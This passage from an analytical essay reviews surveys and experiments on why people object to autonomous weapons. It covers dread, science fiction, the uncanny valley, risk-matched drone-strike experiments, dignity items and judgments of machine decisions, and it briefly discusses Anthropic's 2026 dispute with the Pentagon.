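The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new the hazard was and whether the people exposed to it had chosen the risk. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises most of them with two scores. The first, dread, is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed. The second, the unknown, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. A nuclear reactor accident scores high on both, and riding a bicycle scores low on both.

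Dread mattered more. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

The surveys of autonomous weapons described below did not use Slovic's scales, so the table only estimates how the weapons would score. It includes piloted drones because a quality that both kinds of weapon share can't explain why people prefer the piloted kind.

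| Quality | Autonomous weapon | Does a piloted drone share it? |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Nobody can call it back once it is out of contact | Less: the pilot can hold fire |
| Catastrophe | A few people could launch thousands at once | Less: each drone needs a pilot |
| No consent | Nobody in the target area agreed to the risk | Yes |
| Novelty | Few people have any experience of it | Partly: armies have flown them for decades |
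| Poor visibility | Nobody can watch the program choose | Partly: nobody sees the pilot's thoughts, but people know roughly how pilots think |

Lack of consent can't explain why people would dread an autonomous weapon more than one controlled by a person, since the people below agreed to neither. The other qualities could make autonomous weapons more frightening, but a catastrophe would take a fleet of them. The drone that killed the commander fired one missile and killed one man, so anyone who dreads a catastrophe on hearing about that strike must be thinking of what such weapons might do elsewhere.

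Researchers could test how much of the objection is dread by asking people about two weapons that choose their own targets: one short-range drone with an off switch, and a swarm of ten thousand drones. People moved mainly by dread should object much less to the single drone. People who object because nobody decided that a particular man should die have no reason to find his death less wrong if the single drone killed him.

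### What people write when asked why

Some people describe their reaction as fear. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a May 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Carpenter told them that humans pilot drones but that several nations were developing weapons that could target and fire independently. Asked how they felt about this trend, 39% were strongly opposed, 16% were somewhat opposed, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure.

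Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She had sorted about half of the comments when she wrote *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* for openDemocracy. Among opponents, the most common reason was that machines cannot judge a situation as well as humans can. Many others mentioned accountability, empathy or possible errors, and a "significant number" called the idea "terrifying", "frightening" or repulsive. She returned to the comments the next year for the political science site Good Authority. Three of the four most common labels for opponents' reasons were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents simply recoiled, calling the idea "creepy and inhumane" or "sick". Very few mentioned a robot uprising.

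So fear was present but was not the main reason people gave. The reasons people give are weak evidence of what caused their opposition. Someone who recoils from a thing and then has to explain why may well write something more respectable than "it's creepy", such as "machines can't judge", which is easy to think of. But people can also be terrified of something because they think it is wrong, as many are of torture, so the word "terrifying" doesn't show that the fear came first.

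Carpenter herself thought the main theme was "human nationalism", the feeling that certain acts belong in human hands. She warned on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that her first sorting was preliminary. Her description fits the intuition well, but like the most popular answer in the Ipsos poll, it restates the judgment more than it explains it.

Opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well informed and people with military connections, above all those on active duty. This is hard to explain as fear of the unknown, because people who know more about war might be expected to find its weapons less mysterious. But a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only a handful of serving soldiers, and people who know about war don't necessarily know about software. One of these soldiers objected to removing empathy from conflict and added, "A person knows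 they are hurting others." This objection has little to do with dread and is close to Koch's proposed standard that whoever kills must be aware of killing a human being.

### The influence of films

One popular theory is that this dread comes from Hollywood. The writer Joshua Foust argued that the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and *Battlestar Galactica* had taught Americans that independent machines would be humanity's downfall. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

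Carpenter's survey tested this theory in two ways. She asked half the respondents about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". She also described the campaign for a treaty to half of them as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and to the other half by its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. But with only about 500 people in each half, she could easily have missed a difference of four or five percentage points.

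For the other test, the survey asked people which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Carpenter reported in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that neither the order nor having seen *The Terminator* made a significant difference.

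In 2018, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis, apparently of the same survey, as *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* and summarised it for Good Authority. They again found that neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on respondents as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition only among the keenest viewers.

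The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons may reflect the kind of person who watches it more than any effect of the films. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films matter to fans, because the survey varied the order. But neither result answers Scharre, because nearly every adult American in 2013 had grown up with stories about murderous robots, and a minute's reminder adds little to that. To find out what people would think without the films, researchers would need to study people who had never come across such stories.

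In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon (2015) describe a related difficulty they call "Terminator Bias". People who are asked about autonomous weapons without much explanation may imagine the ones they have seen in films. Respondents in both halves of Carpenter's survey could have done this, whatever the wording, and comparing the two halves would not reveal it.

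Fiction can also make killer robots likeable. Carpenter's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) lists several that audiences are supposed to like, including R2-D2, the android officer Data from *Star Trek*, and the reformed Terminator of the second film, who protects people. A reader replied that some of these robots may count as good only because they kill bad robots.

Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States through YouGov in the winter of 2022–23. It described four kinds of story about AI in war: AI giving its makers smarter weapons, AI overthrowing its makers, AI as a companion or guardian, and what it means to be human. In all four countries, people most often said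 that the story about smarter weapons had influenced their thinking. The uprising came second, except in Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

Bode and colleagues also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such technology. In India 57% of respondents said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while in Japan 51% were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, 50% of Indians, 42% of Americans, 58% of the French and 76% of the Japanese said they did not know.

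Half of the Americans reported an influence that Young and Carpenter could detect only among fans. But people are often poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and these respondents had just read descriptions of four kinds of story, which may have prompted them to say yes. Bode and colleagues looked for themes in the answers and did not try to measure causes.

Without being prompted, people wrote that they worried about machines that rebel, but also about machines that malfunction and bad people who use machines that work. Bode and colleagues concluded that the Terminator might be less influential than most people assume.

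### Mistakes that no human would make

People who fear that machines will malfunction may fear that they will make too many mistakes, or that nobody can predict what those mistakes will be. Suppose that pilots hit the wrong person in four strikes out of a hundred, nearly always for reasons other people can understand, such as mistaking a farmer's hoe for a rifle at dusk. A program hits the wrong person in only two strikes out of a hundred, but one of its victims is a woman hanging out washing at noon, and the engineers cannot work out why it fired.

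The program makes half as many mistakes as the pilots, yet there are reasons to worry about it more. The pilots' mistakes involve hoes seen at dusk, so villagers can leave their hoes at home in the evening, and an officer can forbid strikes at that hour. Nobody can take similar precautions against the program's mistake, because nobody knows what about the washing caused it.

Mistakes that nobody foresees may also happen all at once. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 strikes, each with a 1% chance of killing the wrong person. If the mistakes are independent, as they roughly would be with thousands of separate pilots, about 100 strikes will go wrong, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose every drone runs the same program, and there is a 1% chance that some unforeseen condition makes them all fail together. Otherwise none fails. The average is still 100 mistaken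 strikes, but the army now has a 1% chance of making 10,000 mistakes. Real programs would fall somewhere between these extremes.

Someone can understand the numbers in this example and still prefer the pilots, because the expected toll is an average and a person can reasonably care about the worst case as well. Dread can therefore be reasonable even when it is out of proportion to the expected toll, which is how it is often described. The example also raises a problem for outcome-matched experiments. Telling people that the pilot and the program carry the same risk of killing a civilian fixes the average, but respondents may still imagine that the program's failures would be stranger or come in greater numbers.

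Respondents who doubt the figure and rely on their own estimates of how often drones err have some reason to do so. Good test results show how a program behaves in conditions similar to the tests, whereas armies have centuries of experience of how tired or frightened soldiers go wrong.

Some unpredictability is part of what makes a weapon autonomous. Sparrow's definition requires some uncertainty about the weapon's targets even when it works perfectly. If an army knew in advance exactly whom a drone would attack, it could have given the drone a list of names. Engineers could make a weapon's failures easier to foresee without removing that uncertainty, so the fear of strange failures is an objection only to weapons whose failures are hard to foresee. Someone who is still uneasy because the officer did not know who would die is making a different objection, that nobody decided to kill the person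 who died.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic cited both kinds of fear in a dispute with the US government. The American military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In early 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, insisted that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

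Anthropic gave reliability as its reason for refusing to supply autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that the best current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the department make those systems more reliable, and he wrote that the weapons also needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

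The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave different kinds of reason for the company's two refusals. It said that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but that mass surveillance of Americans violates "fundamental rights". The company was evidently willing to object in principle, but in this statement it did so only about surveillance.

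Amodei said at more length in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Anthropic was "not categorically against" the weapons. He worried that they would shoot civilians or their own side, which is a fear of error. He also said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved in a technical sense. Fear of unpredictability is different, but he used it to support the same conclusion about reliability.

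One remark in the interview does sound like an objection in principle. Amodei called it a fundamental principle that officers should decide matters of war rather than leave them "completely to a machine". This is hard to reconcile with an offer to help develop weapons that choose their own targets, unless he meant "completely" literally and would accept such weapons in a war that officers still direct.

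A company in a public quarrel with its customer will choose reasons it can defend, so these statements are poor evidence of what anyone at Anthropic felt. They do show that people can refuse to help build autonomous weapons now while accepting that machines may one day decide to kill.

Amodei also worried about the people who would control such weapons. He imagined one person or a small group coordinating an army of 10 million drones, and wanted a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". Some of Carpenter's respondents feared that a future tyrannical government would use the weapons against Americans, and Bode and colleagues found that many people worried about malicious users.

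This fear does distinguish a program from a pilot. A ruler who wants to massacre his opponents with piloted drones needs many pilots to agree, and some may refuse. Making the machines more reliable would not help, because perfectly reliable machines would carry out the massacre as ordered. The fear is therefore non-contingent in the sense that better technology alone would not remove it, though laws and divided control over the weapons might. But the fear is about who commands a fleet, and it gives little reason to think that the commander in the drone strike was wronged.

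### The uncanny valley

People may also find autonomous weapons eerie. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they come to look more human, until the robots look almost human and the warmth turns to unease. The warmth returns only when the likeness is complete. Mori called this the uncanny valley, after the dip it makes on a graph of warmth against human likeness. One of his examples was an artificial hand that seems real until someone shakes it and finds it cold. He had no measurements to support the conjecture.

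Psychologists still disagree about why humanlike machines are unnerving. One theory is that people struggle to tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine, and find the effort unpleasant. Gray and Wegner, who ran the experiment with electric shocks, proposed in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012) that a humanlike face is unnerving because it suggests that the machine can feel.

Gray and Wegner showed some people a video of a robot's humanlike face and others a video of the same robot from behind, where its wiring was visible. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and were more inclined to think it could feel. The effect also appeared when Gray and Wegner only described a supercomputer in words. People found it more unnerving if it could feel than if it could plan and act, or if it was simply powerful. A description of a man who could not feel also unnerved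 people.

If uncanniness explains the intuition, giving a drone feelings should make its decision to kill seem worse. Heyns and Docherty would expect the opposite, because they object that machines cannot appreciate what a life is worth. Carpenter's respondents similarly complained that a machine has no remorse, empathy or conscience, and none of the comments she quotes expresses alarm that a weapon might feel something.

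The man without feelings is a closer match. People expect humans to feel, and they may expect the same of anyone who decides to kill, so an unfeeling program in that role could disturb them as the unfeeling man does. But this is nearly the objection Purves and colleagues made with their sociopath, and it concerns what the killer lacks rather than how strange it looks.

People can easily see minds in machines. Millar and Moon describe a 2012 experiment in which participants had a long conversation with a robot called Robovie, which asked them questions, paid them compliments and tried to make jokes. Robovie then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Half of the participants said it was conscious, and 73% said it could think. A drone high overhead does none of this, so people have much less reason to sense a mind in it.

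### When a humanlike robot makes a moral choice

Uncanniness can explain a moral judgment only if an eerie appearance makes the same decision seem morally worse. Two experiments suggest that it can. In the first, 150 people at a public library in Espoo, Finland, read three dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. Each dilemma came with a picture of the decision-maker: a man, Honda's plainly mechanical robot Asimo, the more humanlike robot Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of Sonny and a human face. Some participants read that the decision-maker sacrificed the one person, and others read that it refused to. All of them rated how moral the decision was from 1 to 7.

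Participants rated the same decisions as less moral when the humanlike robots made them than when the man or Asimo did. The second experiment, with about 400 people online and four dilemmas, gave the same result. The difference was small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations judging by the reported statistics. It is also unclear whether creepiness caused it, because the blended face's decisions were not rated significantly less moral than Sonny's, although people in earlier tests had found the blended face creepier. Participants may instead have been unsure what they were looking at.

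Other evidence that disgust makes moral judgments harsher is weak. Millar and Moon cite an experiment in which people sitting at a dirty table judged wrongdoing more severely than people at a clean one. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed many experiments of this kind in 2015 and found that the average effect was small, and close to zero once they allowed for unpublished experiments that found no effect.

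The uncanny valley predicts that people should object more to a humanlike robot soldier than to a faceless drone. The available evidence gives little support to this as an explanation of the intuition. Carpenter's phrase "lethal robots" should bring a humanlike figure to mind more readily than "robotic weapons" does, yet opposition hardly changed, although words are a weak substitute for pictures. Film audiences like Data and the reformed Terminator, but human actors play them, so they don't look uncanny. A proper test would show people the same killing by a drone and by robots that look more or less human. It would also include versions in which a human operates each machine, to separate the effect of appearance from that of autonomy.

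Even if people did object more to the robot soldier, their objection to the drone would still need explaining. In the experiments on moral dilemmas, people penalized the humanlike robots but not Asimo, which looked like a machine, and a drone looks even less human than Asimo. The two drones in the strike on the commander look exactly alike, so appearance can't explain why people object to one strike and not the other.

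But a machine can be eerie because of what people know about it. A car that pulls up with nobody at the wheel may startle a bystander, even though it looks like any other car. Learning that no one is flying the drone could have a similar effect. That feeling should fade as people get used to the machine, as it did with lifts after they stopped having operators. It should also be about as strong for a drone that delivers parcels as for one that kills.

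## What do people choose when a human-piloted and an autonomous strike carry the same risk?

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) described a planned drone strike to 999 Americans and asked whether a pilot or a computer program should carry it out. The Ipsos poll had offered no such comparison. Some respondents also read that the two drones were equally likely to hit civilians by mistake.

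### A camp in a village

The survey ran online in June 2022. Respondents read a scenario in which their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Respondents also read a short explanation of the difference. Attacking from the air would keep the UN's soldiers safe, but either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

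Rosendorf and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to five groups. The control group read nothing about the size of the risk to civilians. The other four read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, for how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. Two of these groups read that the risks were equal, and one of the two also read that officers in the chain of command had to keep the risk down and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. The remaining two read that the piloted drone was riskier, modestly in one group and substantially in the other.

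The researchers kept the figures fairly low because a strike with a high chance of killing civilians would look indiscriminate whoever chose the targets. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in which about one in eight people killed by American drone strikes was a civilian.

The equal-risk version comes close to matching the outcomes of the two strikes, but it equalizes only the danger to civilians. Respondents did not learn whether the two drones were equally likely to destroy the camp, so they could have preferred the piloted drone because they expected it to succeed more often.

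### How much risk it takes to change people's minds

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The article reports most of its other results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one.

We can use these ratios to calculate how many people chose each option. Seven per cent of the 216 people in the control group is 15 or 16, and only 16 fits the published ratios. So 16 people chose the autonomous strike and 200 chose the pilot, which gives odds of 0.08. The odds in the equal-risk group were 2.01 times as high, or about 0.16, so 28 of its 202 people chose the autonomous strike and 174 chose the pilot. The same calculation gives the numbers in the other rows.

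| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its size | 16 of 216 | 7% | |
| Equal for both drones | 28 of 202 | 14% | 2.01 against the control group |
| Equal, and officers will be held accountable | 31 of 189 | 16% | 1.22 against equal risk |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 117 of 188 | 62% | 10.24 against equal risk |
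| Substantially higher for the piloted drone | 137 of 204 | 67% | 1.24 against modestly higher |

The tenfold rise in the odds corresponds to an increase from 14% to 62% in the share choosing the machine, or about four and a half times as many people. That is still a very large change for one piece of information.

The other steps are much less certain. The increases from 14% to 16% and from 62% to 67% could easily be due to chance. The doubling between the control group and the equal-risk group is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not when the researchers exclude people who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weight the sample to resemble the American population. The experiment provides good evidence that people switch when the machine is safer, but only weak evidence that telling them the risks are equal changes anything.

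Participants read randomly assigned versions, so the groups should be alike, and we can treat their answers as those of one population facing increasing risk from the pilot. At equal risk, 86% chose the pilot. When he was modestly riskier, 38% did. So about 48% preferred a pilot but would give him up to make civilians somewhat safer, assuming that nobody became more favorable to the pilot as the risk increased. About 33% chose him even when he was substantially riskier.

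Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that a ban might lose public support if machines became better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. That policy prediction seems right, but the 48 may still have objected in principle. Someone can think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill and also think it worse to kill more villagers. Purves and colleagues take much the same view of their own objection.

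The switch also occurs outside the United States. *Mind over Metal* (2026), by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, though the Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

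In the same experiment, the enemy was a terrorist group for some respondents and an aggressive state for others, because earlier studies had often used terrorists, and people may approve of almost any weapon against them. This made no significant difference. The result counts somewhat against the idea that people tacitly have a contract between soldiers in mind, because respondents should then have been more reluctant to send the machine against a state's troops. But the state was the aggressor, so respondents may have cared little about what its soldiers were owed.

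### An officer who answers for the strike

Among respondents who read that the risks were equal, the sentence about accountable officers raised the share choosing the autonomous drone by two to three percentage points. With groups of this size, that result is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about ten. The sentence may have had a small effect, but it should have had a large one if people were mainly put off by having nobody to blame. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the comparison in another survey of 1,037 Americans and again found no significant effect.

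Blame might matter to people even if the sentence made no difference. One possible reason is that they may have already assumed somebody would answer for the autonomous drone. The second survey counts against this, since 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone than for civilians killed by the piloted one, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility.

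Or people might not have believed the sentence about the officers. It had no significant effect on these answers, and those who had read it still thought accountability was harder with the machine. It also described the same accountability for both drones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a story mentions accountable officers, but not what would happen if people believed an officer would answer for the program's mistakes.

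The answers to the second survey are better evidence on whether people object to the machine because of missing accountability. Respondents who saw a large difference in accountability between the pilot and the machine were no more likely to choose the pilot than those who saw none. The odds ratios were 0.99 for legal accountability and 0.98 for moral responsibility, where 1 means no relation.

When Rosendorf and colleagues asked respondents in the main experiment to explain their choice in their own words, only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility. Accountability was a common concern in the Ipsos poll, but people there chose from a list. People seem to recognise the problem when somebody raises it, but it doesn't seem to be why they choose the pilot.

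### Asking about dignity

A month after the main experiment, 836 of the 999 respondents answered three more questions, each on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read that their government was considering a new autonomous module for executions in prisons, and rated whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each respondent's score for concern about human dignity was the average of the three answers.

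People with higher scores were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone. Rosendorf and colleagues call this limited support for the dignity explanation, but the support may be even weaker. The statement that only humans should kill humans nearly restates the intuition, so we would expect people who agreed with it to prefer a human pilot. The statement about terrorists has nothing to do with machines. The item about the execution machine is the most relevant, but a court would presumably have chosen who was to die, whereas the drone's program chooses its own targets. Because the answers were averaged, it is impossible to tell which of them produced the relation. The relation also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

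The link between the score and people's choices also depended on the risk. Among people who had read that the piloted drone was even modestly riskier, the score was no longer a statistically significant predictor of their choice. Rosendorf and colleagues infer that many people set the concern aside when the machine would be safer for civilians.

Respondents in the survey of 1,037 people compared being killed by the program with being killed by the pilot, and 71% saw no difference in dignity. Yet 41% thought being killed by the program was less ethical. They were more likely to choose the pilot, while those who thought it less dignified were not. In the main experiment's written answers, nobody used the word "dignity" or complained that the machine would treat people as objects.

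This result counts against Rosert and Sauer's hope that talk of dignity would catch on. Rosendorf and colleagues advise campaigners to combine moral arguments against automated killing with arguments about accidents.

The 71% result is less damaging to the philosophers' arguments than it seems, because several of those arguments can be made without the word "dignity". One respondent wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't." Another complained that a computer feels no emotion and would not care who the target was. Heyns would have called both points about dignity. The respondents evidently thought they were describing what a killer ought to be like. When asked about the victim's dignity, they may have thought that a missile from a drone is equally undignified whether a person or a machine launches it.

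### Did people believe the figures?

Most people in the control group who chose the pilot said they expected him to make fewer mistakes. They wrote that software could not yet tell civilians from insurgents, or that a drone with a pilot was less likely to do something unexpected. To find out how large a difference people expected, Rosendorf and colleagues gave the control group's story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk that each drone would misidentify its target. On average, they estimated about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

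These people then chose a drone. For each percentage point safer they thought the autonomous drone was, relative to the piloted one, their odds of choosing it were about 1.036 times as high. Closing the average gap of 18 points should therefore multiply the odds by about 1.9 (1.036^18). In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.0, which is roughly what would happen if they had believed the statement. But the 2.0 figure is so uncertain that the match may be luck.

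The same calculation fails for the next step. At 1.036 per point, multiplying the odds by ten would take a change of about 66 points, but the experiment did it with a modest difference in risk. Part of the discrepancy is probably noise, because people's guesses about drones are rough, which makes any relation between those guesses and their choices look weaker than it is. Still, the jump seems to depend more on whether the machine would spare any civilians than on how many. Once respondents read in the story that one drone is safer, they have a reason to choose it that is hard to argue with, and a bigger difference adds little. The story also gave them few other facts to choose by, so some may have concluded that the researchers expected them to act on this one.

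There is good reason to suspect that many respondents did not fully believe the stated risks. People guessed that even the pilot would misidentify his target 37% of the time, about three times the one-in-eight share of civilian deaths that helped guide the researchers. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the stated risks were well below what most people expected. To accept that the risks were both low and equal, a typical respondent had to lower his estimate of the error rate for both drones, and by 18 points more for the autonomous one. A respondent who moved only halfway to the stated risks would still think the autonomous drone nine points more likely to hit the wrong person.

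### Being made to choose

The survey let people reject both drones, but anyone who did then had to pick one, and the main results count only that pick. A pacifist who rejects both and reluctantly picks the human-piloted drone therefore counts as preferring a pilot, so the experiment partly shares the weakness of the Ipsos poll.

The more serious problem is that a forced choice records which option people prefer but not how strongly. Imagine a hundred respondents with no moral view about machines. Each accepts equal risk as the best available estimate for the two drones, but suspects that the program's record may make it look slightly safer than it is. The story gives them no reason to favor the program, so if they all act on that small doubt, all hundred choose the pilot.

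The researchers would then report a unanimous preference for human control in a group where nobody cared much and nobody objected in principle. The actual figure of 86% could have arisen in a similar way. This explanation requires both that people had doubts and that the forced choice kept them from expressing how strongly they felt.

An experiment could reduce both problems. It could let respondents with no preference leave the choice to a coin toss, then ask those who wanted the pilot how many additional civilian deaths per thousand strikes they would accept to keep him. Anyone who would accept none prefers the pilot only when the risks are equal. The two groups who read that the piloted drone was riskier already provide a crude version of this test. More than half of the people who chose the pilot at equal risk would apparently have stopped choosing him at the first increase in risk.

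The strength of people's preference for human control varies across surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71% of respondents wanted their country to use remote-controlled weapons rather than autonomous ones. It also describes a 2024 survey in Japan, by Arai and Matsumoto, that found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so the Japanese result may reflect the scenario as much as the country. Still, it suggests that people do not automatically choose human control when a survey offers it.

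When respondents to the 2015 poll imagined being the target, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one, compared with 71% who wanted their own country to use a remote-controlled one. If the main problem with an autonomous weapon were the wrong it does to the person it kills, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. But the poll did not fix the risks, so some respondents may have chosen whichever weapon they thought was more likely to miss.

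### What doubt about the figures cannot explain

These criticisms don't explain all of the aversion. Among the 300 people who estimated the risks themselves, those who thought the two drones about equally likely to misidentify a target were still more likely to choose the pilot. They can't have disbelieved the figures, because they had supplied them. They may have had other practical worries, such as that the program would fail in stranger ways or would miss the camp. But the most obvious explanation, that they expected the machine to kill more civilians by mistake, doesn't apply to them.

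Even when the scenario made the pilot substantially riskier, 33% of respondents still chose him. A slight preference for humans cannot explain this choice, which by the stated figures put more civilians in danger. Some respondents may have skimmed the figures or rejected them. Others may have agreed with a member of the control group who wrote that if a drone is killing people, it "needs to be done by human hands". The experiment cannot distinguish between these groups, so 33% is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents whose objection to autonomous strikes was strong enough to outweigh a substantial added risk to civilians. A larger share may have had a weaker objection.

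Rosendorf and colleagues also tried to separate moral reasons from practical ones statistically. They tested whether people's choice of drone could be predicted from their answers about eight possible differences between the two, including cost and how far each would restrain leaders from using force. The three answers that predicted the choice were about the risk of misidentifying targets, the chance of completing the mission, and whether killing by a program was more or less ethical than killing by a human. So people's ethical judgment predicted their choice even after the analysis accounted for their beliefs about mistakes and success.

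However, that analysis used only about 160 people. If they chose the autonomous drone as rarely as the main experiment's control group did, only about a dozen of them chose it, which is too few to compare eight explanations reliably. The results are especially weak evidence against the other five explanations, which did not reach significance.

When people rate uses of weapons instead of being forced to choose between two, those who see no difference can give both the same score. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports ratings of this kind from 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, whom Ipsos surveyed in January 2026. They rated six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. Support was lower for lethal uses and for those that left more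 to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

General distrust of AI does not seem to be why people ranked autonomous killing last. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to support its military uses less, but across the six uses together, those people were slightly more supportive. They suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. The survey did not hold outcomes fixed, though, so people may have ranked autonomous killing last because they expected it to go wrong most often.

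An earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), comes closer to excluding that explanation. They described to Americans a military strike that had killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous it was, the less people approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. Because the civilians in this story were already dead, respondents did not have to predict what the weapon would do or trust anyone's figures about it.

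The amount of blame respondents gave to commanders and operators stayed the same however autonomous the weapon was, which suggests that they disapproved of something other than recklessness. If they had thought that the commander took a greater gamble by sending a more autonomous weapon, they should have blamed him more, just as people may disapprove of a doctor who tried an untested drug even if the usual one would also have failed. This is not conclusive, because respondents may have blamed the commander more for taking the gamble and less because he had not picked the target himself, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

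## Is the same killing judged worse when a machine decided it?

Most respondents in the drone surveys chose a weapon before anyone knew what it would do. Researchers can avoid some of the problems with such choices by asking people to judge a killing that has already happened. Half of the participants read that a human made the decision, half read that a machine did, and neither group knows about the other version. So someone with a slight preference for humans can't express it by picking the human. If participants judge the killing more harshly when a machine decided it, researchers can also measure by how much.

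### What the two stories must share

For the comparison to work, the two cases should differ only in who made the decision. The deaths and the odds must be the same in both, or readers may assume that the program took a bigger risk than an officer would have.

Orders matter because a pilot who fires on a superior's instructions may have a justification that he would lack if he fired on his own initiative. The decider's knowledge also matters. An officer who sees children in the street and fires anyway has done something very different from a program that fires because it did not detect them. Few of the experiments hold all of these factors constant.

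### Four different questions

The studies also ask people different things, which makes their results easy to confuse. Applied to the strike on the commander, the questions would be:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Wrongness | Was it wrong to fire the missile? |
| Permissibility | Should a machine have been the one to decide? |
| Blame | Who deserves blame for the death, and how much? |
| Support | Do you approve of the strike, or would you order one like it? |

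People can object to a machine deciding to kill without thinking that the killing is worse because a machine decided it. If a spectator at a tennis match shouts "out" and the ball was out, the call was right, but the spectator had no authority to make it. The intuition that machines should not decide to kill is a judgment about what is permissible. Some philosophers also say that the machine's decision wrongs the victim, and if ordinary people agree with them, they should think the strike itself was worse.

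### Who may make the decision

People rate the machine worst on permissibility. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) gave 242 people from the United States and Canada a story in which an American drone over Baghdad detects a man hiding in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire a missile, despite the danger to bystanders. The missile fails to kill the terrorist but kills four children on their way to school.

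Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions, that he or it should be the one to make them, and that he or it should be forbidden from doing so. With the last rating reversed so that higher scores meant more approval, the average was 2.97 for the colonel and 1.69 for CompNet. Bigman and Gray report the gap as 1.26 standard deviations, although their averages and standard deviations give about 1.17. Either figure is very large for an experiment of this kind.

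However, the story gave participants a strong hint by describing the colonel as having a great capacity for compassion and CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the experiment with 243 people and left those descriptions out. The gap was still 1.03 standard deviations.

Another experiment, with 485 people, tested whether people were just reacting to the dead children. Half read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. This better ending raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between the colonel and CompNet. Across both endings, the colonel averaged 3.53 and CompNet 1.90, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

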